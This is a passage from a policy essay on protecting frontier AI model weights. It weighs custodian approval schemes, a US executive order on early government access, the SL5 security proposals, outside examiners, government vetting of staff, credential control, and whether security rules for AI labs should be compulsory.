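But cancelling credentials by nationality can disrupt the company's own security. Suppose any two of three custodians can approve decrypting a model, and one of them is a foreign national. After such an order, both remaining custodians must be available for every decryption. If each custodian is available 80 percent of the time, as assumed earlier, the chance of reaching enough custodians drops from 90 to 64 percent. If two of the three are foreign nationals, nobody can decrypt the model until the company appoints another custodian,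 and doing so in a hurry is risky.

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that took a voluntary approach. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* reports that the order contains a provision stating that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing of AI models. This provision limits how officials can interpret the order, but it doesn't remove their powers under other laws, such as export controls.

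The executive order created a classified category, the "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models belong in it. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, participating developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and they could work with the government to choose those partners. The order gives no criteria for the choice.

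Agencies had 60 days, until about 1 August, to write the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in mid-October that the administration had still not published it, so it was unclear which models it covered and whether developers could share them with other governments. In his title, he calls the arrangement a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". A foreign hospital or a university that wants early access can't know whether it needs hardware keys, vetted staff or only a US address.

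### Proposals and who would check them

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option of reaching Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029. Its draft gives outsiders no enforcement power, and a company's own security officers would approve the construction of its protected rooms. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study that defined SL5, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

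Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility and no longer as a private business decision. They address their proposals to the president, who can act faster than Congress but may not be able to compel companies. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, considered whether existing law lets a president require vetting of AI models. It quickly dismissed two of the three most likely statutes and thought the third, the Defense Production Act, was unlikely to provide a stable basis. A presidential order requiring security keys could face a similar objection, though the government can require them in its own contracts without a new law.

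*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes rules modelled on those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. US agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels, with safeguards for each. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as the Pentagon stations staff in its weapons suppliers' factories. An on-site examiner could ask to watch two custodians approve a decryption, which would address the difficulty with California's law.

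| Proposal | Who would check | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Draft SL5 Standard | Mainly the company itself | Nothing beyond the company's own authority |
| Hazard levels with examiners | Independent examiners inside companies | Report failures that carry legal consequences |
| Chip Security Act | The Commerce Department | Use its export powers against diversion |
| Rasser's review agency | A federal agency, with review by the courts | Restrict a model after a validated finding |
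| Verification between states | Each state, using signed evidence from chips and possibly inspections | Detect a breach and respond to it |

Hardware gates are meant to restrict access, but outside evaluators need access to do their work. Daily Sabah reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in December for independent evaluators to be allowed to examine developers' internal systems. RUSI finds no agreement on how much access is enough, and under the EU code, access need only be "appropriate".

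A secure room is one way to give outside examiners access to a model while keeping it secure. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) suggested on-site research environments. An examiner would enter with a badge, leave phones and drives outside, and study the model on a terminal that can't export files. Someone would then have to check the examiner's notes for secrets before the notes left the room. If the company checks them, it could remove an embarrassing finding and call it a security risk. A third party could check them instead, or the rules could let the company remove only certain technical details and require it to record each deletion.

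The draft SL5 Standard makes such visits awkward. Anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort in a Red Zone, so an examiner might have to inspect the company's security while accompanied by one of its employees. A regulator could ask for examiners with that clearance, but someone would have to vet them, and each additional person with access is another possible target for a foreign intelligence service.

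Verification between states raises the same problem with less trust on both sides. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) recommends that the United States speed up work on technology that would let parties that distrust each other make agreements about AI. For example, two governments might agree to limit the size of training runs, and flexHEG-type chips could then sign statements about the computation they had done.

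Signed statements from a state's declared chips provide no information about its undeclared ones. To find those, each government would also need sales records, location checks or the right to visit suspicious buildings. Both governments would have to trust whoever manufactured the chips and certified their keys. A government that suspects a rival of tampering with chips in the factory would have little reason to trust their signed statements, and might insist on inspecting a random sample of the chips or adding its own monitoring device.

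### Should the rules be compulsory?

Competition is the best reason to make security compulsory. If isolating a network or limiting staff access slows research, the company that does it first falls behind those that wait. A rule that binds every developer removes most of that disadvantage, at least within one country. A company also bears only part of the harm if a rival state steals its model. It loses business, but other people would suffer from any cyberattacks the state carried out with the model.

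An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) goes further, comparing the leading labs to private nuclear facilities. It argues that transparency rules can't protect the labs from state espionage, which is right at least in the sense that publishing a security plan doesn't stop a spy. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

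The case for voluntary standards rests on how quickly the threats and the technology change. Suppose a 2025 law had required everyone who handles weights to use a security key based on P-256, the curve in most keys then on sale. That would have been reasonable advice, but after the December 2026 warnings, companies might have had to wait for legislators to change the law before they could replace those keys. Detailed rules can also lead companies to spend money on what an inspector can see. New badge readers are easier to show an inspector than a hardened internal network, even if an attacker is much more likely to come through the network.

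A rule can avoid much of this by stating the result it requires. It could require a login that resists phishing, a private key that can't be exported and approval by two people, and leave the choice of algorithm to a standards body that can update it. But a less specific rule depends more on the examiner's judgement, and the companies being examined also want to hire people with the skills to examine them.

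RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5, the highest security level, was not yet achievable. A law requiring it immediately would either stop frontier development or go unenforced. Requiring SL3 first, with later deadlines for SL4 and SL5, seems more workable, although state-backed attackers could attack before those deadlines.

### Government vetting of company staff

Unlike a company, the government can check a weight custodian against intelligence records, and it knows more about which foreign services are trying to recruit. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that sharing this knowledge would help both the companies and national security. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies.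 The memorandum listed help with vetting staff as one possible form of assistance.

Just Security argues that vetting could help foreign employees. Without it, a government worried about spies may exclude everyone with a foreign passport, as the June order did a week later. With individual checks, a French engineer who passes might keep her job. This would work only if the government treated passing the check as sufficient, and the June order made no exception for vetted staff.

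But the government would also gain influence over who may work at a private company. An official who can reject a custodian without giving reasons could also reject a researcher who has criticised the administration. The company would probably not resist, because keeping someone the government had rejected would look reckless if a theft followed. Employees of defence contractors who lose a clearance have long been able to see the reasons and appeal, but staff at an AI company that partners informally with the government may have neither right.

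Limiting government checks to custodians and others who can copy the weights would reduce the harm from a mistaken or political decision, since a rejected employee could move to other work. But the checks would miss engineers who have no access to the weights but could memorize and leak research secrets, which the draft SL5 Standard covers along with weights.

### Who controls the credentials?

The type of credential affects how much power its issuer has. A security key bought in a shop still works at other AI services after one of them bans its user, but the authority that issues a government smart card can revoke it everywhere at once. This is useful when someone steals the card or its holder turns out to be a spy. If every frontier developer accepted only such cards, the same authority could also exclude a journalist or a foreign scientist from all of them.

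In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI, as they have of other powerful weapons and technologies, and he thinks the security risks are real. He worries that this will create a self-perpetuating concentration of power, with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees" controlling the systems. He wants security measures that distribute some of the power. Fist and colleagues reject regulation that is likely to concentrate power in a few companies. A costly security mandate could have that effect, since a developer with billions in revenue can build a Red Zone more easily than a start-up can.

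RUSI thinks the danger lies in private negotiations between governments and companies. Without a shared standard for access, each developer has to bargain alone with a government that can damage its business. Anthropic was in that position in 2026, after the US government designated it a supply chain risk. If a standard were published, a company could cite it when officials asked for more access than it allows.

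The argument for restricting users begins with actual misuse. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used an AI model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Checks on users might have stopped or slowed the group. But restricting only the newest models would not have covered this case, because the group used a model that ordinary customers could buy and relied for much of the work on software it had built around the model.

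Academics could lose access without anyone deciding to exclude them. The executive order describes trusted partners as a way to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, which fits a bank or a power company. But a university group that studies how models fail doesn't run critical infrastructure, and its students may come from a dozen countries. Buying each student two security keys would be relatively easy, but many departments don't have the staff to check nationality, replace keys as students leave and prove that the group's computers are secure.

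Foreign users have alternatives, which weakens the security case for shutting them out. RUSI reports that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and expects further restrictions to lead more countries to do the same. No developer can require a hardware key for a model that people have downloaded. According to RUSI, the strongest closed models still have an advantage in advanced hacking, so restricting them can give defenders some time, depending on how quickly open models catch up.

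Rasser proposes in War on the Rocks that the law limit the government instead of the technology. Congress would create an agency that could restrict a model only after an independently validated finding and a written determination. The government would have the burden of proof, the agency's orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines, and courts could review them. The same rules could apply to revoking a person's credential. An agency could suspend a key immediately in an emergency, but the key would start working again unless the agency justified the suspension in time. A missed deadline could therefore restore a spy's access, so an emergency suspension might need a short extension that only a judge can grant.
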